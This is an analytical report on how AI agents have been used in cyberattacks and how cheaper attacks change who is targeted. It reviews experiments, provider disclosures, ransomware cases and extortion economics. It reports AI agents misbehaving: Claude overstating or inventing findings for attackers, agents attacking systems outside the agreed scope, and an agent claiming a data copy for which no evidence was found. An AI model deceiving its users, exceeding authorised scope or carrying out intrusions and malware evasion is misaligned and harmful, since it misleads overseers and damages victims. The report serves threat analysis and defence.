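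The models were also improving fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task they could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, revising its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. At the faster rate, the length grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, roughly the time between the releases of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

### What an expert adds to an agent

A user may need little skill to direct an agent on a well-defined challenge, but more on an open-ended attack. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on a simulated company network with an outer zone open to the internet and three internal zones behind it. The researchers grouped 40 penetration testers into pairs with similar experience. In each pair, one tester chosen at random could use a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model, while the other had no AI. Each tester had eight hours.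 The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

| | Testers alone | Testers with an agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the agreed scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The agent working alone found many flaws, but none of them got it past the outer zone. It kept working on one website that yielded many findings but no further access. A tester whose agent had stalled on the same website moved it to another one, and from there the agent reached the internal network. A second tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it broke in after the tester told it to search more widely. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

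The testers intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight or nine minutes each. Nearly half the time, they told the agent what to do next. Each tester earned $150, and model use added only about 5% to that, so the expertise cost much more than the AI.

All of these testers had hands-on experience, so the experiment can't show whether a beginner would have made the same decisions. A single run of the agent is also weak evidence, and a stronger model might not have needed the help. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved AISI's hardest range without an expert directing it. But a tester without AI got the best score in the experiment, so the agent didn't make up for every difference in skill.

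### What 832 banned accounts show

Experiments can only approximate what criminals do, because criminals choose their own targets and tools. Guru and colleagues examined what criminals had asked for, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The study leaves out other accounts banned for the same reason that year because they lacked enough detail to show which attack techniques the user had sought help with.

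Each account's risk score is the sum of up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for what the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Users also shifted towards the later stages of attacks. They asked for help more often with finding user accounts inside a network (up 8.9%) and automating data theft (up 6.2%), and less often with developing attack tools (down 12%) and phishing (down 8.6%), the use of deceptive messages to gain access. These changes were modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

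Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled. The correlation between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was weak (0.28), so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in that score. The number of techniques users drew on didn't vary much with skill either. The average was about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

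Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026. After studying AI logs and files that attackers had left behind on computers, it judged that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Unskilled attackers made malicious programs that more or less worked but could barely update or improve them, while skilled attackers built tools that surprised the researchers.

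The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's score measures how worrying a case is, and Guru and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict whether the attack will succeed. A beginner who asks for help moving through a victim's network can score highly and still fail. Talos looked more closely at what attackers achieved. AI may therefore have narrowed the gap between beginners and skilled attackers more in what they attempt than in what they achieve.

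A provider's own sample may be misleading. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. Anthropic also sees only misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may avoid its monitoring by using open-weight models or other providers, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). If so, the sample understates what the best attackers do. It would also cover a narrower range of skill, which tends to make the link between skill and risk look weaker than it is.

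Skill is also hard to measure. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who delegates work in a few words could look like a beginner. Talos's sample has a different bias, because Talos learned about attackers from the evidence they failed to remove. Both samples probably miss the most careful attackers.

### The skills that remain

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the target. A criminal has to decide which organisations have something worth stealing and might pay to get it back or keep it private. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* reports that people selected the targets even in the heavily automated espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed. An agent can help compare targets, but a spy still has to know which secrets matter to the government paying for them.

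The supervisor also has to judge whether the agent's results are real. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings from testers who used an agent. The study's averages imply a rejection rate of about 19% for testers without AI, so the agent's users were only somewhat less reliable. The larger problem was that the agent's users submitted far more findings to check, 411 compared with 139.

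Knowing the business can help a user as much as knowing how to program. Talos describes the operator of a bulk-email scheme who had limited programming skills but knew a lot about sending email. The operator repeatedly noticed that the AI's delivery figures were implausible and made it diagnose its own mistakes. Someone who knew neither subject might have believed the figures.

Staying hidden is harder to delegate. In Anthropic's sample, 84% of the users sought help with evading defences, most commonly with disguising malicious code. Disguising code can hide a program from security software, but it doesn't stop attackers from revealing their own identity. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), a low-skilled attacker who used AI agents to breach at least 14 companies also asked an agent to edit a résumé that included their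 full name and location, and left the record of the conversation on somebody else's server.

Agents can also draw attention by doing more than they need to. Yu and colleagues found that testers with an agent took 505 actions against out-of-scope systems, compared with 8 by testers without one. A criminal has no agreed scope, but each unnecessary probe gives a defender another chance to notice the attack.

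AI-assisted attackers mostly use familiar techniques. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which used Anthropic's data, found that fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to the technology publication TechTarget. The report described AI's main effect as "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", in a passage quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). It added that this judgement might already be out of date, and its data did not cover Mythos. Familiar techniques also still work against companies that don't watch for them, including many small firms.

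A break-in also doesn't earn the attacker any money by itself. Someone who has copied the dental wholesaler's customer records still has to find a buyer or persuade the owner to pay, and then receive the money without revealing who they are. The agents that helped to breach the 14 companies estimated what the stolen data was worth, but they also refused most often at this stage. Their logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money.

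Even before generative AI, criminals had trouble using all the access they could get. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls the 2016 breach of Uber. The attackers had a program that found more than 100,000 working logins to companies' private code. They ranked the companies by website popularity and began with Uber. They had used only one other login by the time they were arrested.

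## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Most public accounts of AI-assisted attacks come from AI providers and security firms. A provider can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but it sees the victim's network only through what the attacker's tools send back. Security firms can examine the victim's machines, but they often have to infer from the traces how much of the work an AI did. Victims rarely publish anything. In each of the main cases below, the only source for at least one important fact is a single company's statement.

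### Thirty targets at once

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. This heavily automated operation, which later scored 100 for risk, went on long enough to trigger the company's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the rest of the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

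The attackers chose the targets. After that, a person stepped in mainly to approve the next move: whether to break in, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. Claude did most of the work in between. Anthropic gives the times for two examples:

| Part of the operation | Claude working alone | Person reviewing and approving |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
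| Searching and copying a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

By these figures, people supplied 1 to 14% of the working time. Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign is somewhat higher, at 10 to 20% of the effort, presumably because people also had to pick targets and start each operation.

The 80–90% figure for the AI's share of the work is an estimate based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which nobody could have typed. That is good evidence of automation, but a poor measure of how much the AI and the humans each contributed. An ordinary scanning program also performs thousands of actions without help, while a person might order a break-in at a government agency with one short message. Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighed automated actions against human decisions, or whether it counted the work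 of building the attackers' harness.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, though there may have been others. If a handful means five, the group got into about one target in six. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. The group also took login details and system settings from other victims, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

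Claude often overstated its results and occasionally invented them. For example, it reported logins that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other defenders could compare with their own records, and gave no reasons for attributing the group to China. It is also hard to tell whether the report serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The company gains nothing from admitting that spies used its product, but the report also advertises the product's capabilities, and Anthropic used it to argue that defenders need the same abilities.

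CSIS considered the campaign significant but doubted that it was representative. It said that the case was one of the first of its kind and that a state-sponsored group had probably carried it out, so the case didn't show what attackers with fewer resources could do. Anthropic answered in September 2026 that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

### Spies and extortionists in 2026

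That claim appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they show what some attackers have managed but not how common such attacks are. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so the cases don't show what attackers could do with the best AI of 2026.

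In one case, a Russian-speaking operator spied on Ukrainian officials, European diplomats and companies that make drone technology. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, an espionage group associated with the Russian state. The operator copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. In a separate part of the campaign, the operator stole email records from at least eight organisations. The operator also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

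A person made each targeting decision in this operation and adjusted the instructions that drove the automated parts. AI agents did much of the rest, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, though Anthropic does not give a percentage for their share of the work. The agents also monitored whether security products had begun to detect the operator's malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders have long slowed attackers down by learning to detect their tools, because replacing a tool took time and skill. Anthropic argues that AI can now replace tools faster than defenders can detect them, "at least in theory".

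Outside evidence supports part of this case. The operator compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi in order to reach particular guests, a method that Microsoft had reported on in July 2026. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that the operator had only scouted or planned to attack.

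The report's main criminal case involves several operators whom Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a provider of online business software and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator copied more than 2,100 sets of access credentials, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another operation went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

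The largest reported theft was from a technology provider, which lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. The operators posted the data on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, although Anthropic doesn't say that they copied them all. Some details come only from the criminals. They claimed they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, and one said that two companies paid him or her bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 after he or she had broken into their systems and extorted them.

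### Fewer attackers, or less skilled ones?

Anthropic concludes from these cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argues that a state spy, a loose collection of criminals and a political activist each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

The cases support this claim better if it is about the number of attackers than if it is about their skill. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were well established before they had capable agents. Another group in the report, made up of Chinese speakers, found more than a dozen possible unknown vulnerabilities in one month. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they are weak evidence for Anthropic's claim because they were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

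The activist is a better example. In spring 2026, this person worked alone, using stolen access to AI models, to attack 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search service that exposed individuals linked to a political movement. Anthropic says that AI is turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, but it doesn't report what this one could do without AI. The evidence might have looked much the same whether the activist was a beginner or an experienced programmer whom Claude made ten times faster.

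### A ransom that bought nothing back

An extortion attack reported in July 2026 gives a clearer view of an operator who seems to have lacked skill. Sysdig, a cloud security company, called it the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent got into an exposed server and then reached its real target, a second server that held an organisation's databases. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and several whole databases, and left a note demanding bitcoin.

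The evidence that an AI did this is strong. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose or ranking databases by how profitable they would be to destroy. After one failed login, it worked out the cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It also adjusted to several other failures in ways a fixed program couldn't have.

There is less evidence that the AI did everything. Clark doesn't know where the agent got the password for the second server, so a person may have supplied it. The agent wrote in its comments that it had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Clark found no proof of a copy. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, AI agents also negotiated with the victim, but Clark's account includes only a ransom note with a contact address and no negotiation.

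The extortion was badly botched. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The payment address matched an example in bitcoin's technical documentation, which the model could have reproduced from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark can't tell whether the model made the address up or the operator used that wallet.

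Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, cited the lost key and the doubtful address as reasons for caution. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes his broader objection that many reports forgot the operator. Walton thinks a person directed the agent and behaved like an amateur. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same.

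These two views are compatible. The agent could apparently break in and destroy data for an amateur, but it didn't give the amateur a workable way to make money. The victim was worse off than if a competent extortionist had carried out the attack.

Clark doesn't explain how Sysdig came to observe the attack, but a reference to text planted for the agent to read suggests that the first server was a decoy. Sysdig reconstructed the damage to the second server from code it had captured on the first, and the victim has not given a public account.

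### From six hours to no human at all

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly series, draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigates, misuse of the company's Gemini models, and its analysts' research.

The September report described an attacker, probably a criminal, who used one organisation's cloud systems to steal thousands of login credentials from others. The attacker planned, built and carried out the campaign in under six hours. AI agents searched for weak systems and fixed problems as they arose, without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Mandiant's investigators uncovered the operation.

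The six hours may not include the time somebody spent preparing the playbooks the agents followed, which the press accounts don't report. The accounts also differ on who first broke in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* credits the AI agents, while SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker broke in first and set up the agents afterwards. Neither covers what happened to the stolen credentials, so it isn't clear how much harm the campaign did.

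John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, is most concerned about speed. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), he predicts that criminals will prefer attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". He also thinks it is safe to assume that every attacker now uses AI in some way.

Ten weeks after the September report, Google disclosed the Russian speakers' fully automated attack. Their system used newly released security fixes to build attacks on the flaws the fixes were meant to close. Otto reports that data on a server used in the operation pointed to victims among French media, entertainment and education websites, but does not say how many there were or what they lost. Google did not name a group or government. It inferred from comments in the hackers' code that they spoke Russian, which is reasonable but not conclusive,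 since an attacker could leave such comments to mislead investigators.

Google also found attackers using openly available AI harnesses against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. It counted 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If such cases appeared independently at a rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would happen by chance about once in 37 years. They aren't fully independent, however, because one group may use several vulnerabilities in the same campaign. The count also doesn't show that AI found any of them, and defenders with better tools may be noticing attacks they would once have missed.

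A lot of AI-written attack code doesn't work. In October, after developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were useless, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

Google, like Sysdig, sells security products. On the day it published its November findings, it also published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its own AI defence product. This commercial interest is a reason to want a second source, especially for the word "first", but not a reason to think that Google made up the attack.

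### What the incident counts can show

Miessler's tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents*, can suggest a trend, though individual cases can't establish one. Reports in which AI only assisted a person rose from 67 in 2025 to 98 in 2026 (up to 17 November). Reports in which AI did attack work itself rose from 13 to 79, accounting for about two-thirds of the total increase.

At least part of this shift is probably real, though some of it likely comes from changes in what people choose to publish. If every attacker uses AI for something, as Hultquist assumes, a criminal who gets a model to draft an email is no longer newsworthy. But if the real mix of attacks hadn't changed since 2025, publishers would have to have become about four times as likely to report a case in which AI did attack work, relative to one in which it only assisted. That is a large change for one year, and tests over the same period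 found models getting much better at attack work.

The tracker grades the evidence for each report, rating 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. In a confirmed case, the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and gives evidence. The grade doesn't necessarily mean that anyone else has checked the claim, and it doesn't measure how much the AI did or how much damage followed. Many reports lack a second independent publisher, and 31 of these are known only through an incident database.

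The tracker also includes crimes that many people wouldn't call hacking. All five of its 2023 entries involved a faked voice or face, including a fake kidnapping and a fraudulent video call, so comparing 2023 with 2026 partly means comparing impersonation with break-ins.

CSIS cites CrowdStrike's estimate that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, while the tracker's total roughly tripled. The growth rates can differ because CrowdStrike counts attacks by these adversaries and the tracker counts published reports.

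### Old attacks done faster, or new campaigns?

In spring 2026, CSIS argued that AI has so far mainly saved attackers time and labour on what they were already doing. On this view, policymakers who worry about wholly new kinds of attack may neglect the ordinary ones.

In much of the later evidence, attackers also used known methods. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen logins and deceptive emails, and exploited systems that lacked security updates. The 2025 espionage group relied overwhelmingly on openly available security tools. Clark found nothing novel in the methods of the July extortion attack, which exploited weaknesses that had been public for years. Axios reports another case in which a lone hacker, using well-known methods, took 72 hours to finish an attack that would normally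 have taken weeks.

Public reports of attackers using AI to work on previously unknown vulnerabilities are still rare. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's May 2026 report documented the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working exploit for such a vulnerability. The activist and the Chinese-speaking group also worked on unknown vulnerabilities.

A campaign that uses only old techniques can still be new if nobody could previously have found enough people to run it. The newer cases matter most on this point. Besides the activist and the Chinese-speaking group, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting one successful method to each. The operation tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model.

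| Operation | Who ran it | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | State-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful |
| Chinese-speaking group | Several people, including two undergraduates | About 50 | At least 3 |
| Political activist | One person | 42 | At least 14 |
| Campaign against AI companies | Criminal operation of unknown size | About 30 | Not reported |

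The activist's campaign is the most persuasive of these cases. Studying 42 organisations, getting into a third of them, and writing the software to exploit the results is work for a team. Without AI, one person would probably have had to skip most of those targets. Conor Sherman, Sysdig's security chief, told Axios that attackers are now trying for goals "that historically they might not have gone after".

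Large numbers of victims don't show this by themselves, though. The ShinyHunters affiliate reached about 200 organisations by breaking into one supplier they had in common. Criminals could do that before AI, and they were already scanning the internet for badly maintained systems. A comparison between the same attackers with and without AI would settle the matter, but none of these reports has one. Anthropic's statement that a campaign would once have required many skilled people is an informed judgement, because the company has seen the operation, but it hasn't seen the same attackers attempt it without AI.

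CSIS's reading is still right about techniques. Since the spring it has become too cautious about whole campaigns, although the evidence against it comes from a few unusual cases. The system that Google reported in November is the hardest to describe as only speeding up what attackers already did. Attackers have always tried to exploit flaws after a fix is released and before victims install it. But a person had to study each fix and build an exploit for it, so it made sense to concentrate on the most valuable flaws. A system that does this work unattended can go after the less valuable ones too.

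## How does cheaper attacking change who is attacked and how much harm follows?

Criminals who attack for money need targets that bring in more than they cost to attack. AI makes attempting a break-in cheaper, so some previously unprofitable targets become worth attacking. But the attacker still has to turn a break-in into money, and AI has lowered the cost of that step much less.

### The break-even point

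Suppose an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A success brings in *V*, but the attacker has to spend *m* on turning access into money, for example by negotiating with the victim or laundering the proceeds. The attacker pays *c* every time and *m* only after a success, so attacking pays on average when

*p*(*V* − *m*) > *c*

The break-even value is therefore *V* = *m* + *c*/*p*, where *c*/*p* is the cost per success. *V* is an average over all break-ins, including those where the victim refuses to pay. The formula has no separate term for the risk of arrest, but an attacker could count it as part of *c* or *m*.

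The table shows the break-even value for an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time. The figures are illustrative.

| Cost of an attempt | Break-even value if *m* = $5,000 | Break-even value if *m* = $0 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| $50 | $6,000 | $1,000 |

When attempts become a hundred times cheaper, the attacker with no monetisation costs can profit from victims worth a hundredth as much. For the attacker who spends $5,000 monetising each success, the break-even value falls only to about a seventeenth of what it was, or $6,000, because the $5,000 stays the same. Cutting the cost of an attempt again, from $50 to $5, would lower the break-even value only to $5,100.

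### Small firms, cheap failures and old software

Cheaper attempts change little for an attacker who already goes after large targets. If a victim is worth $1 million, the average profit per attempt rises 11%, from $44,750 to $49,700.

Cheaper attacks can make small firms profitable targets. Suppose that one in five firms like the dental wholesaler would pay $40,000 to keep its records private, so *V* is $8,000. The attacker loses an average of $4,850 per attempt if each attempt costs $5,000, but makes $100 if it costs $50. At the lower cost, attacking 1,000 such firms would produce 50 break-ins, 10 payments and a profit of $100,000. All 50 firms would have to clean up afterwards, including the 40 that paid nothing.

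Attackers can also afford to fail more often. An attacker whose attempts succeed 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Those failures would cost $1,000 at the new price, compared with $100,000 at the old one, which is enough to put many criminals out of business.

Some systems have been fairly safe because few people use them. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program can use it against everyone who runs the program, so specialists preferred to attack popular software. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarises a 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues in which an exploit is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. If each victim yields $500 on average, cutting the development cost from $200,000 to $2,000 lowers the number of victims needed to break even from 400 to four.

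Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that the lower figure is realistic for some work. According to lucavauda, the model built a working exploit for a known flaw in Linux for under $2,000. It also found a flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. Experts have examined both systems closely. Obscure business software has had much less scrutiny, so its flaws are probably easier to find.

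lucavauda concludes that small businesses and multinationals may end up "in the same market". That goes too far, because a criminal who can handle only a few victims at a time will still prefer rich ones. Hard targets also remain scarce. One buyer of exploits still offers up to $7 million for a complete way into an iPhone, which it would have no reason to do if anyone could produce one for a few thousand dollars.

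### Getting paid

Researchers who study the economics of cybercrime have long argued that technical skill isn't the main limit on it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study led from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, uses a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to examine how criminals have taken up AI.

Hughes and colleagues found that AI had caused little disruption to cybercrime. Most cybercrime already relied on ready-made programs and scripts, so beginners gained little from asking a model to write new ones. AI coding assistants mainly helped people who were already skilled, because using them well still takes considerable knowledge, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Hughes and colleagues also say that many criminal businesses struggle to grow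 because of the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out (turning the proceeds into usable money).

The study appeared in March 2026, before any model had finished AISI's network ranges, so its findings about agents may already be out of date. The point about cashing out is older and doesn't depend on how good the models are. The study also doesn't cover states or serious organised crime. Forums show only what criminals talk about, and somebody with a profitable new method has good reason to keep quiet.

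*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews earlier research that reached the same conclusion. Levchenko and colleagues traced purchases of goods advertised by spam and found that a few banks processed the vast majority of them. Spammers could easily replace a blocked website or server, but not a bank. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* points out that cryptocurrency has since made it easier for extortionists to collect money and hide where it went.

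Cryptocurrency doesn't make victims willing or able to pay, though. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts considered ransoms from companies with revenues of $10–50 million. They agreed that the size of a payment depends mostly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, and that more skill adds little to it once an attacker is reasonably competent.

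The extortion group Clop has repeatedly tested whether more victims mean more money. It uses a flaw in one widely used business product to steal data from many organisations, then demands money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how often the victims paid, based on the company's own work helping organisations respond to extortion. The last column multiplies its estimates.

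| Clop campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | More than 25 |
| March 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| Later in 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

In the third campaign, the number of victims more than made up for their reluctance to pay, but a year later it didn't. A fifth campaign, in 2025, took sensitive data from companies that mostly couldn't tell what they had lost. Those conditions once favoured extortionists, but the campaign still had one of the worst results for the attackers. Coveware thinks companies have learned that paying doesn't remove their duty to notify regulators and customers, or stop the thieves from keeping a copy of the data.

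The type of data stolen still makes a large difference to how much victims pay. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company GuidePoint had confirmed no payments from the latest campaign by Clop, which named about 71 victims and mostly took engineering files. Payments that GuidePoint traced to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. GuidePoint attributes the difference to the greater pressure regulators put on companies that lose customers' personal data.

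Cheaper attacks may also make victims less willing to pay. A victim who pays for silence relies on a criminal's promise, which is worth less when more criminals are unreliable. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 theft in which somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second group turned out to have samples of it. Later victims have another reason to refuse if an amateur's agent loses the encryption key, as in July's extortion attack. Hughes and colleagues also expect more automation to make criminals compete harder for the same vulnerable machines and payment channels. These effects would reduce *V* in the formula as *c* falls.

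Policing is a weaker limit. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Dutch police arrested a suspected associate of ShinyHunters, and Spanish and German police dismantled another group. But CivAI notes that most police forces won't pursue cases whose victims are abroad. If a cheap attack hits many small firms in many countries, each force may decide that its own case isn't worth the time.

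AI could also make cashing out cheaper. CivAI argues that criminals have left most stolen data unused because it is hard to profit from, and that AI could pick out the most sensitive items and tailor a threat to each victim. Hughes and colleagues point out that criminals can also use the AI tools that legitimate companies are building for administration and customer service. If *m* fell from $5,000 to $500 in the example, the break-even value at $50 per attempt would drop from $6,000 to $1,500. Making attempts free would lower it only to $5,000. However, the experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling* expected even highly capable models to increase ransom payments only modestly.

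### Attackers who don't need the money

An intelligence service doesn't have to negotiate with victims or launder money, so *m* is only the cost of reading and using the stolen information, and *V* is whatever that information is worth to the government. AI has reduced *m* too. In the Russian espionage case, AI agents sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The right-hand column of the first table therefore describes states better than criminals. A state may now find it worth breaking into a minor supplier or a local official's mailbox, even if the chance of learning anything useful is small.

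The same applies to people who attack for political reasons. The activist who targeted 42 European organisations wanted to expose people linked to a political movement, and publishing their records did that without anyone paying a ransom. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has even less to do after the break-in. The fall in ransom payments does not protect against any of these people.

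North Korea is the main exception, because its hackers steal to raise money. lucavauda cites an estimate that they took $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. About $1.5 billion of that, roughly three-quarters, came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February, according to *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for CSIS. North Korea's income therefore depended much more on finding a very rich target than on attacking many small ones. The thieves still had to launder the money, but they had little reason to fear arrest at home.

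### Are there more victims?

Extortion groups run leak sites, where they name victims and threaten to publish their data. Three companies that monitor these sites each found a record number of victims in the third quarter of 2026. Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec), GuidePoint 2,760, and Comparitech 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). GuidePoint's total was 75% higher than a year earlier.

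The rise fits the prediction that cheaper attempts lead to more attacks, but there are other explanations. The criminals write these lists themselves, and nobody confirms them. One group listed most of its victims in a single batch in July, and those seem to have been older cases.

Groups also often remove victims who pay, so the lists grow when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Among the clients GuidePoint helped negotiate, the share who paid fell from 50% to 21% in a year. If payment had fallen this much everywhere, and groups had removed everyone who paid, this alone would have made the lists nearly 60% longer. The real effect was probably much smaller, because GuidePoint's clients are few and unusually hard hit, and the overall share of victims who pay was already low in 2025.

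The criminal market has also become less concentrated. Pogorelec reports that 117 groups named at least one victim in the third quarter, 42 of them for the first time. Groups outside the top ten named just over half of all victims, up from 29% in the first quarter. This is partly due to a 2024 police operation against LockBit, once a leading group, whose partners may then have moved to rivals. AI may make it easier to start a new group, but so does a supply of experienced criminals looking for new partners.

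More ransomware attacks haven't clearly brought attackers more money. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Ransom payments fell 8% in 2025, to about $820 million, while claimed attacks rose about 50%. Income per claimed attack therefore fell nearly 40%.

GuidePoint's few cases from 2026 show the same pattern, with more victims but slightly less money collected. In the third quarter of 2025, GuidePoint handled 18 negotiations, and nine clients paid an average of $240,000, or $2.16 million in total. A year later it handled 29, and six clients paid an average of $321,000, or $1.93 million in total.

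### Are the victims smaller?

The median victim in Coveware's cases had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the previous quarter. If AI is leading attackers to target smaller organisations, that number should be falling. Organisations with 11 to 100 employees made up 18% of the cases, about the same as those with more than 10,000.

This is weak evidence against the prediction, because small firms are less likely to hire a company like Coveware. Coveware's figures also vary a lot between quarters. The median payment fell to $150,000 in the second quarter and then rose to $400,000 in the third, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). One busy group can change these figures. In both quarters, one group was taking client files from large law firms by phoning staff and tricking them into giving it access, a method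 that doesn't rely on cheap software exploits.

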